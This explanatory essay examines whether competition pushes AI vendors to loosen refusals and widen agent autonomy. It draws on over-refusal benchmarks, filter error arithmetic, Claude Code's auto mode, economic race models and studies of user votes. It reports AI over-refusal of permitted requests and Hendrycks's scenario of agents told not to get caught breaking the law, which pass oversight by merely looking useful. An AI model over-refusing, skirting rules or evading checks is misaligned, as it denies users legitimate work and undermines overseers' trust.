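# Does the market reward AI products that refuse less and act more on their own?

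## Refusals, autonomy and the ways to measure demand for them

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, and a set of restrictions on what the model will do for a customer. The company that trains the model and sells access to it (the vendor) sets most of these restrictions, and a business that uses the model for its own staff or customers (a deployer) can add more. Some restrictions stop the product from helping with certain requests, and others make it wait for a person's approval before it acts.

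Restrictions can prevent harm, but they can also annoy paying customers who meant no harm. It isn't obvious whether competition pushes vendors to loosen or tighten restrictions, since a rival with fewer of them may look more useful or may look like a liability.

### Which requests, and how much without asking

A refusal is a response in which an AI product declines to do what the user asked. If the request was harmless or legitimate, the refusal is an over-refusal. For example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting tricks to watch for, and the product replies that it can't help with theft. Many responses fall between refusal and full compliance. In partial compliance, a product answers the safe part of a request and leaves out the rest. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the responses by what they delivered,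 because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. They classified 17% as full compliance and 4% as partial compliance, which they defined more broadly to include answers to any recognisable part of the request.

Researchers first measured over-refusal with test sets. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts generated with a language model, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones. These sets measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts written to look harmful, but not how often real users send such prompts or whether they leave after a refusal.

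*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude's vendor Anthropic, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of an agent. It defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Autonomy is how much an agent does between human decisions. A permission prompt is the agent's request for approval before it takes an action, and auto-approve is any setting that lets it act without such prompts.

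A single product can give an AI wide autonomy while restricting what users can ask of it, as Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have run since August 14, 2026 in a mode that replaces permission prompts with an automated check. The check allows routine actions and blocks those that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. A programmer can therefore leave it alone for hours to rewrite a large program. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks every request to the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models,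 and that a request to write an exploit, meaning working code that attacks a software flaw, may go to the older and weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

A model can also refuse little without being autonomous. Röttger and colleagues found that the 2023 chat version of Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, complied with even their most unsafe prompts. It was a plain chat model without tools, so it had no autonomy.

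Autonomy also comes in degrees. Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people kept clicking "approve" but stopped reading. Some users confined the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake does little damage but which takes more setup. Others switched off every prompt with a flag that has "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a user's rules forbidding particular tools still apply in this mode, as in every other.

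### Where refusals come from

Some refusals come from the model's training. The vendor rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering the rest. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that this produces a brittle yes-or-no boundary based on the request and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI has since moved to training that scores the answer instead, which favours partial compliance. When a vendor strengthens training against violent requests, the model also tends to start declining innocent ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but shares words with questions about killing animals. Standing instructions have a similar effect. Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without the paragraph of instructions that Meta originally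 supplied. The model fully refused 38% of their safe questions with the instructions and 14% without them.

Other refusals come from a separate filter, usually a smaller model that classifies each request first. Flagged requests get a stock refusal and never reach the main model. Filters differ a good deal in quality. In tests reported in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless queries but let through more than half of the harmful ones.

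Switching to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, is a milder restriction. The user sees a notice and gets an answer from a model that can do less damage, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. The request fails if the weaker model's own safeguards also block it. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so an agent can trigger one with text its user never typed.

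### Why any filter over-refuses

Because harmful requests are rare, over-refusal is very hard to avoid. Suppose a filter receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. If it catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, it makes 1,094 refusals, of which 999 are mistakes. Fewer than one in eleven of its refusals are justified.

If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the filter refuses and *e* the share of harmless requests that it refuses, the filter makes *e*(1 − *h*) / (*c* × *h*) false refusals for each true one. With the numbers above, false refusals outnumber true ones when less than about 1% of requests are harmful.

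Some working filters have far lower error rates. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* covers two generations of a filter aimed mainly at weapons-related requests. The earlier version added 0.38% to refusals of harmless queries, and the later one refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. The table applies the formula to those rates, using invented shares of harmful queries and a constant catch rate of 95%.

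| Error rate on harmless requests | False refusals per true refusal, if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | The same, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (the example above) | 10.5 | 105 |
| 0.38% (Anthropic's earlier filter) | 4.0 | 40 |
| 0.05% (Anthropic's later filter) | 0.5 | 5.3 |

The problem shrinks as the filter improves and grows as the harm becomes rarer. Published over-refusal rates can't supply the error rate for this calculation because they depend so heavily on the choice of prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested one fixed group of models on several test sets and found average refusal rates of 6% on OR-Bench, 12% on XSTest and 40% on its own set, which included only prompts that at least one model had already refused.

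Vendors also over-refuse on purpose. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it blocked nearly all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged the risk of a biological weapon to be worse. As a safety margin, it set the filter to block questions that were well short of dangerous. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which in its own tests cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%, though questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there.

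Researchers disagree about whether a safer model must also refuse more harmless requests. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, so models that refused more of one generally refused more of the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of safe prompts. The model with the highest rate still produced harmful content for 11.7% of toxic prompts, while a small Qwen model from China stayed under 1% on both measures. The results differ partly because Cui and colleagues scored a model as safe when it refused a toxic prompt, while Al Hasan and Biswas also accepted a harmless answer. The later study also leaves out the big commercial products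 and includes several small regional models with weak training. Most likely, the trade-off is strong for a vendor that only makes an existing filter stricter, and much weaker for one that spends money on a better filter.

False alarms hurt customers more than an average error rate suggests. They are concentrated among nurses, security testers and biologists, whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, and they accumulate over a long task. If an agent's job involves 200 independent checks, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about one job in ten hits at least one. Autonomy and refusals are separate choices, but a vendor that sells long unattended runs has more to lose from a filter that often raises false alarms than a chatbot vendor does.

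### Whose demand, and whose costs

Consumers pay a monthly subscription or nothing, and can change products in an afternoon. Developers who build software on a vendor's model pay by use, and some already have a second vendor's model connected. In a company, administrators backed by lawyers and a security team choose the restrictions that staff run into. Government agencies buy through contracts, which can require a restriction or require the vendor to remove one.

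Vendors already treat smaller customers and enterprises differently. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams, it left the mode off for Enterprise customers unless an administrator turned it on, to give administrators time to review the change. It also said it planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers, so the difference may be temporary.

Courts, insurers and regulators also change the consequences of each choice. A court can order a vendor or deployer to pay damages, an insurer can raise a premium or exclude losses caused by an AI product, and a regulator can fine a company or forbid a feature.

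Together, these pressures could move AI products towards fewer restrictions, if customers leave over refusals and permission prompts and vendors seldom have to pay for the harms. Products could instead converge on moderate caution, if no vendor wants to be the most annoying or the one in the headlines. They could also split into a guarded product for the public, a looser one for professionals under verified access (a scheme that gives approved professionals a product with fewer refusals) and open-weight models for anyone who doesn't want a vendor restricting them. The direction may differ between refusals and autonomy, or even between subjects within one product. On the same day in August 2026, Anthropic announced both the auto mode default and the looser biology filter for Fable 5, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier for the same model flags harmless requests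 more often during routine coding.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Opinions are the weakest evidence of demand, followed by votes and behaviour, then money and legal outcomes. Evidence is stronger when the people who produce it have more at stake.

A survey can show what buyers worry about and which words they use for it, but respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion, so their answers may not match what they buy. A manager who tells a pollster that safety comes first may renew the contract for the faster product the next week.

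Votes are a better measure because they record a choice between real responses. On a comparison site, a person reads two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and picks one. With enough votes, a researcher can estimate how much refusing lowers a model's chance of being picked. But the voter isn't choosing a product to use regularly, and won't suffer if the winning answer was dangerous.

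Behavioural data comes from people doing real tasks. Researchers can measure whether users send another message after a refusal (re-engagement), how often they turn on auto-approve, or how long an agent works before it stops. These measures need interpretation. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works per turn, and warns that a faster model shortens turns, more ambitious users lengthen them, and an influx of new users changes the mix of users. When other companies build agents on its models, Anthropic can study only single actions and cannot see any human review that happens later. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate could mean that users want the agent to go ahead, or that they approve out of habit without looking. Vendors also hold most of this data, and publish it when they have something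 to launch.

Spending is the best evidence of what customers want. But customers who subscribe, cancel or move to a rival are responding to the whole product, including its capability, speed and brand as well as its restrictions. They may choose a model that refuses less because it is better in other ways. The cleanest evidence would come from a vendor that changed only its restrictions, or that sold two versions of one model with different restrictions side by side.

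Legal outcomes are the strongest evidence only of what a company can be made to do. A vendor can ignore a survey and absorb some lost subscribers, but it can't ignore a judgment, and an insurer's exclusion can stop a deployer from switching a feature on. Legal outcomes are weak evidence of what users prefer. Court cases are also few and slow, and outsiders often can't tell which restriction, or missing restriction, led to a settlement payment.

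## Economic models of competition over restrictions

People who expect competition to remove restrictions from AI products usually reason from natural selection or from races in which the careful competitor loses. Others expect customers to abandon products that make damaging mistakes. Economists have modeled versions of both ideas, and the results depend mostly on who bears the losses from those mistakes.

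### Selection for fewer limits

Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution applies to AI systems as well as living things. Evolution requires only that individuals vary, that each generation resembles the last, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because there are many different ones, developers build new systems on old ones, and companies copy whatever works best. A trait that helps a system spread will therefore become common, even if nobody intends it.

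Hendrycks thinks competition favors AI agents with weak restrictions. In his example, companies give agents a goal and side-constraints, which are rules to follow while pursuing it. Some companies replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The looser rule allows everything the strict one does and more, so he expects agents under it to do better in general. He also expects agents to gain autonomy. In his account, staff check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction the company drops the checks to save effort, and companies that keep them lose to those that drop them.

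Hendrycks draws his evidence from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess in the 2010s by playing against itself, was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to understand. He concludes that developers have repeatedly given up control for better performance. He concedes that some economic incentives favour safer models, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them.

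This history is about how well developers understand their systems, which customers rarely see, so it's weak evidence about refusals or permission prompts. Extra options only help an agent that chooses well among them. If an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, a customer may prefer one that can't delete files at all. Selection favours whatever customers reward, which could include caution. Hendrycks himself uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and open to security threats.

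### The safety race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

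The simplest case is one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

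*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, or when every team learns everyone's. A leader who can see a close runner-up cuts precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually add risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams cut precautions, and with many teams the winner is rarely a weak one.

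The model describes a single contest for an enormous prize, whereas vendors sell products month after month. In the model, safety only slows a team down, so no customer can prefer the safer product. Applying the model to refusals requires assuming that customers dislike them, which is the point in dispute.

Experiments with race games have the same limitation. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players act as companies and choose Safe or Unsafe development in each of about nine rounds. Unsafe earns more in every round, whatever the rival does, but each Unsafe choice adds to the player's risk of losing everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing such a race chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, and adjusted their choices to their opponent's last move. These experiments are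 useful evidence about how competitors behave when cutting corners is profitable. They don't show whether it is profitable in the AI market, because the experimenters built that into the rules.

### Reliability as a selling point

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to keep people in control of AI systems, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. They also expect companies to give a system more power only after it has done well at less important tasks. In their example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

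Hendrycks describes much the same process, in which an agent earns more freedom by building a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that record as a real test that bad systems fail, but Hendrycks thinks that a system can pass it by looking useful and that the company will then remove the people who might have noticed a problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes, and was heading for closure when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which they also call aggressive, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They believe safety caused much of the difference in how these companies fared. Scientific American likewise reported that Cruise put speed and expansion ahead of safety and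 had no chief safety officer.

Four companies are a small sample, and these four differ in much more than their attitude to safety. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so its failure is better evidence that regulators punish unsafe companies than that customers do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", which seems inconsistent with the weight they put on that licence. Waymo has had safety problems too. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* recounts a 2026 federal investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo issued a voluntary recall to fix the software, but Austin officials reported more incidents after an earlier update.

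Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets don't always reward safety, and list industries where companies raced to the bottom, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. In each, companies could push the cost of accidents onto other people, and customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was. The races ended when regulation made companies bear those costs. Their modern example is social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and where it is very hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm.

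AI products can harm their customers or other people. When an agent wrecks a customer's files, the customer suffers the damage and knows whom to blame. But when a chatbot helps someone make fake intimate images, the customer gets what he wanted and somebody else is hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the example of fake images to explain why companies may spend too little on preventing harm to third parties. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to a less cautious one.

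The reliability argument therefore explains limits on autonomy much better than it explains refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of refusals as a defence against misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they argue that restricting the model will either block useful work or fail to stop determined criminals. They would rather put the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters. Someone who accepts their whole argument could expect customers to reject both reckless agents and chatbots that refuse too much.

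### Formal models of 2025 and 2026

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) extends the race model. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. A firm that quits would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. But UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports another of their findings, that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off.

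Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. They show that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

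Their equations also show how much danger profit-seeking firms would accept. Let *k* be the growth rate of each firm's profits when both race, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, two evenly matched firms earn more by slowing to the pace of safety research only when that risk exceeds (1 − *g*) × *k*. For example, using invented values, if profits grow 10% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the threshold is a 5% chance of disaster a year. Below it, both firms earn more by racing, because they count only their own lost profits and not other people's losses.

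Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product, since a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities adds to the danger. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so they mainly learn how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival slow down and slow down in response. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that if firms learn too late that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster occurs.

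Restrictions on released products are easier to observe than unreleased research. A vendor can test a rival's chatbot on the day of its release and see what it refuses. That should make it easier for vendors to match each other's caution, but it also makes it easier for them to loosen restrictions when a rival does.

In all of these models, a disaster hits the whole industry, so they are a poor fit for the ordinary failures of a chatbot or an agent. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when firms choose to deploy a risky system. If launching first brings an advantage, competition can push firms to launch too early, which is more likely when their systems are similar. But a firm may also let a rival deploy first so that it can learn from the rival's experience. This could lead some vendors to delay a feature such as auto-approve for longer than would be best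 for the industry.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has the economic model closest to everyday AI products. In it, one vendor sells an AI model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes an accident, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The deployer then loses reputation or faces a penalty. Both the vendor and the deployers can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer.

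Tsoy finds that competition generally leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. The rivals lose part of what it gains, so the industry as a whole gains less than the deployer does. The vendor, however, may spend too little, because better safety makes its customers more profitable and it can capture only part of the extra profit in fees.

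These results hold only if safety training never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy assumes that deployers have already chosen the best balance between safety and usefulness and that extra training only reduces errors around that balance, which rules out any loss from over-refusal. The economic model also leaves out catastrophes and counts only accidents that cost the deployer money. Within those limits, it is a good argument that ordinary competition can reward care, at least among businesses that deploy AI to their own customers.

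The effects of regulation are less certain in these models. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety, though a strict one cuts profits and could drive the vendor out of the market. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak standard can lower total spending on safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper's simplified model of costs and its lack of direct competition between deployers.

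### A worked example with two vendors

None of these models includes customers who disagree about restrictions. An invented example shows why that matters. Vendors A and B sell equally good products to 1,000 consumers and 200 businesses. Each consumer brings in $100 a year in profit, and each business brings in $2,000. The vendors split both groups evenly, so each earns $50,000 a year from consumers and $200,000 from businesses, or $250,000 in total.

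To predict what happens when A relaxes its restrictions, economists often use logit demand. Each product has a number for its average appeal, and each customer also has personal tastes that the vendor can't see. A more appealing product wins more customers, but not all of them. If the two products have appeal *a* and *b*, then

A's share = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)),

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Equal products get half the market each.

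Suppose relaxing the restrictions raises A's appeal by 0.4 among consumers, who run into fewer refusals, and lowers it by 0.2 among businesses, which worry about mistakes. With B's appeal at 0, A's share of consumers becomes 59.9% (1.492 / 2.492) and its share of businesses becomes 45.0% (0.819 / 1.819). The table shows A's yearly profit under three policies while B stays strict, for the original business margin and for a smaller one.

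| A's policy | Share of consumers | Share of businesses | Profit, business margin $2,000 | Profit, business margin $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict for everyone | 50.0% | 50.0% | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Relaxed for everyone | 59.9% | 45.0% | $239,900 | $104,900 |
| Relaxed for consumers, strict for businesses | 59.9% | 50.0% | $259,900 | $109,900 |

At a margin of $2,000 per business, A loses about $10,100 by relaxing restrictions for everyone, even though it gains 99 consumers and loses only 10 businesses. At $500, it gains about $4,900. It breaks even at a margin of about $990. The same customers with the same tastes can therefore make either policy more profitable, depending on how much the vendor earns from each group. The think tank CNAS (2026) makes the related point that a company's business model can raise or lower its users' demand for safety.

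If relaxing restrictions adds a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from a lawsuit or a scandal, the average cost is $10,000 a year, which turns the $4,900 gain at the lower margin into a loss of about $5,100. But if someone else bears the damage, A has no financial reason to count it.

Smaller risks produce a race to the bottom. Suppose the business margin is $500 and the yearly chance of the $1 million loss is 0.3%, which costs $3,000 on average. Relaxing restrictions for everyone then raises A's profit by about $1,900 whether or not B does the same. B has the same incentive, so both relax. Each then has half of both markets again but earns $97,000, compared with the $100,000 each would earn if both stayed strict.

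Selling a relaxed product to consumers and a strict one to businesses is the most profitable of the three policies at either margin, as long as the relaxed product causes no expensive accidents. With the 1% risk of a $1 million loss, it is no more profitable than staying strict. The split could also fail if employees use the consumer version at work, or if a scandal in the consumer product drives businesses away. The example assumes a fixed number of customers, but a product with fewer refusals might attract people who had stopped using AI products or had switched to open-weight models.

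### Findings that would count against each account

If Hendrycks is right, refusals and permission prompts should become rarer with each release, and the vendors that cut them fastest should gain customers. A vendor that tightened its product's restrictions without a legal order and still gained customers would be evidence against his view. Rarer refusals alone wouldn't confirm it, because a better filter also refuses fewer harmless requests. To confirm it, the data would have to show that vendors permitted requests or actions they still considered dangerous.

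The race models imply that vendors loosen restrictions most when several rivals are close behind, and the race experiment suggests that a vendor losing ground would loosen first. These accounts would be less plausible if trailing vendors stayed strict while the leaders loosened, or if rivals did not respond when one vendor loosened its restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that customers leave a product after failures that hurt them and that they can trace to it. A vendor that kept its business customers after its agent publicly damaged customers' systems would be a counterexample. So would companies that gave agents wide powers without first trying them on smaller jobs. The argument doesn't imply that customers will abandon a chatbot because it helps people harm strangers, so the success of such a chatbot wouldn't refute it. Tsoy's model has the narrower implication that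 deployers with strong competitors should spend more on safety than similar deployers with weak ones.

The two-vendor example assumes that consumers and businesses want different things. If most businesses chose the relaxed version when both versions cost the same, that assumption would be wrong, and vendors would have little reason to keep a strict version except to avoid paying for harm.

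## Votes, experiments and chat logs on how users react to refusals

The two-vendor example assumed that consumers prefer products that refuse less. That is true for single answers. People vote against refusals by wide margins and often abandon a conversation after one. It is much less clear how far these reactions affect which product people choose, because most people rarely run into a refusal, and researchers have mostly studied visitors to free websites and paid participants in experiments.

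### Votes on single answers

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts and can declare a tie. The analysis covered 49,938 comparisons with a single prompt each and excluded longer conversations, in which people might have argued with a model before voting.

Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which classified 88% of a held-out test set correctly. It separates ethical refusals, made for reasons of safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, made because the model lacks some ability or information (today's gold price, for example). It also identifies disclaimers, in which the model adds a reservation but still attempts the task.

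| Type of response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

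Ordinary answers win only 36% of the time because voters call nearly a third of the comparisons a tie. Excluding ties, ordinary answers win about 52% of the time and ethical refusals about 14%. Disclaimers do far better than refusals, so voters seem to mind a missing answer much more than an answer with a warning.

Weak models might refuse more often and also lose for other reasons, so Pasch ran a regression that controlled for the two models competing, the kind of response the opponent gave, and the length and relevance of both responses. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4. The drop for ethical refusals is larger than the raw gap of 28 points, probably because the raw figures include many pairings in which both models refused.

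Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem to judge the user, while technical refusals look like an ordinary limitation. But the votes don't record reasons, and voters may instead be comparing the refusal with the other model's answer. If one model says it can't look up the gold price, the other probably can't either, so its answer may be a guess. If one model declines to write a rude joke and the other writes it, voters can see that the task was possible.

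Voters punished some ethical refusals less than others. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags violent, sexual, hateful or illegal content. It flagged only 30%, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts. Refusals won 15% of the time on prompts about illegal activity and 17% on hate speech (only 41 cases), but 5% on violent or sexual prompts.

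This is weak evidence that people accept a refusal when they can see the reason for it. The other model is also more likely to refuse a plainly illegal prompt, and 51% of the votes on those prompts were ties. A refusal has a much better chance against another refusal than against an answer, but these win rates don't separate the two cases.

Wording made a clearer difference. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) longer had a win rate 9 points higher, which is a lot when the average is 8%. Those one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Longer refusals probably explain more and offer more alternatives, but Pasch didn't separate those from length itself.

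The effect of refusals on a whole product depends on how often it refuses as well as on the size of the penalty. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the responses, so at 37.5 points each they lowered the average model's overall win rate by about one point. In the two-vendor example, relaxing restrictions raised a vendor's share of consumers by 9.9 points. For votes to shift that much, the strict product would have to refuse roughly a quarter of all prompts, and the relaxed one would have to answer them. This calculation weights every prompt equally, although a customer may remember one infuriating refusal longer than many good answers. It still suggests that refusals matter commercially mainly among people who encounter them often, such as security professionals.

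Arena visitors are also an odd sample, since they chose to visit a site for comparing models, many of them to test the models.

### Using the votes to simulate a market

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, by then called LMArena, to study how refusals affect competition between vendors. They estimated a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how much each feature of an option matters to them. The logit formula in the two-vendor example is a simple model of this kind. Their model covers whether a user sends a safe or a risky prompt, and which language model gives that user the best response when some may refuse.

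They find that proprietary models, whose parameters are private, give better responses and hold larger market shares even though they refuse more. Open models are weaker but refuse less, so they can compete for risky prompts. The leading vendors' strictness therefore makes the market less concentrated. If a regulator imposed one refusal policy on every model, the market could become more concentrated around proprietary models.

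An invented example shows why. Suppose a proprietary model has an appeal of 1, an open model has an appeal of 0, and refusing a prompt lowers a model's appeal by 2 for that prompt. Suppose also that 80% of prompts are safe and 20% are risky, and only the proprietary model refuses the risky ones. By the logit formula, the proprietary model wins 73.1% of the safe prompts, where its appeal is 1 higher, and 26.9% of the risky ones, where its appeal is 1 lower. Its overall share is 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9%, or 63.9%.

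If both models have to refuse risky prompts, both lose 2 on them, so the proprietary model is ahead by 1 on every prompt and its share rises to 73.1%. The sum of the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration in economics that equals 1 for a monopoly, rises from 0.54 to 0.61. The result is the same if the rule makes both models answer, because the open model gained from the difference between the two policies. It's also the same if people stop sending risky prompts, since the proprietary model already wins 73.1% of the safe ones.

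Kireyev and Vitorino's result is consistent with either account of the market. Better answers outweigh extra refusals overall, so a leading vendor can be strict and still attract customers. But it still loses some customers to looser rivals, and a vendor without that lead in quality has more reason to copy those rivals. A leading vendor might welcome a law that made everyone equally strict, although it would be hard to enforce against open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

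These market shares come from votes between models the website picked. So sales of products marketed as less restricted, such as xAI's chatbot Grok, are a more direct test of whether the market rewards refusing less.

### Softer refusals

A vendor can keep its restrictions and still change how its product refuses requests. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States and had each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot, for 3,840 ratings. Each exchange began with a harmless-looking request, and the study assigned the participant a motive for making it. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes wanted them either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive.

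The researchers had GPT-4o write the responses beforehand in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer related subject, partial compliance and a full answer. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for helpfulness, frustration, willingness to use the chatbot again and several other reactions.

People liked the full answer best whatever their motive. Partial compliance came next, lowering every positive rating by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason and redirections fell between partial compliance and flat refusals. The motive by itself made almost no difference to the ratings. When it did matter, people playing someone with bad intentions reacted worse to a justified refusal than people with innocent motives did to a mistaken one, which is the opposite of what would be best for safety. Ratings like these can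 show which refusals annoy people least, but not which requests a product should refuse.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that anything is missing. This differs from answering the safe part of a request and saying what was left out. Some participants may have liked partially compliant responses because they didn't notice a refusal. Someone who really needed the missing details would find out later, after the rating, and might be angrier than if the chatbot had refused. The participants were also playing roles and read one response per request, and their "willingness to use again" was a prediction of their own behavior.

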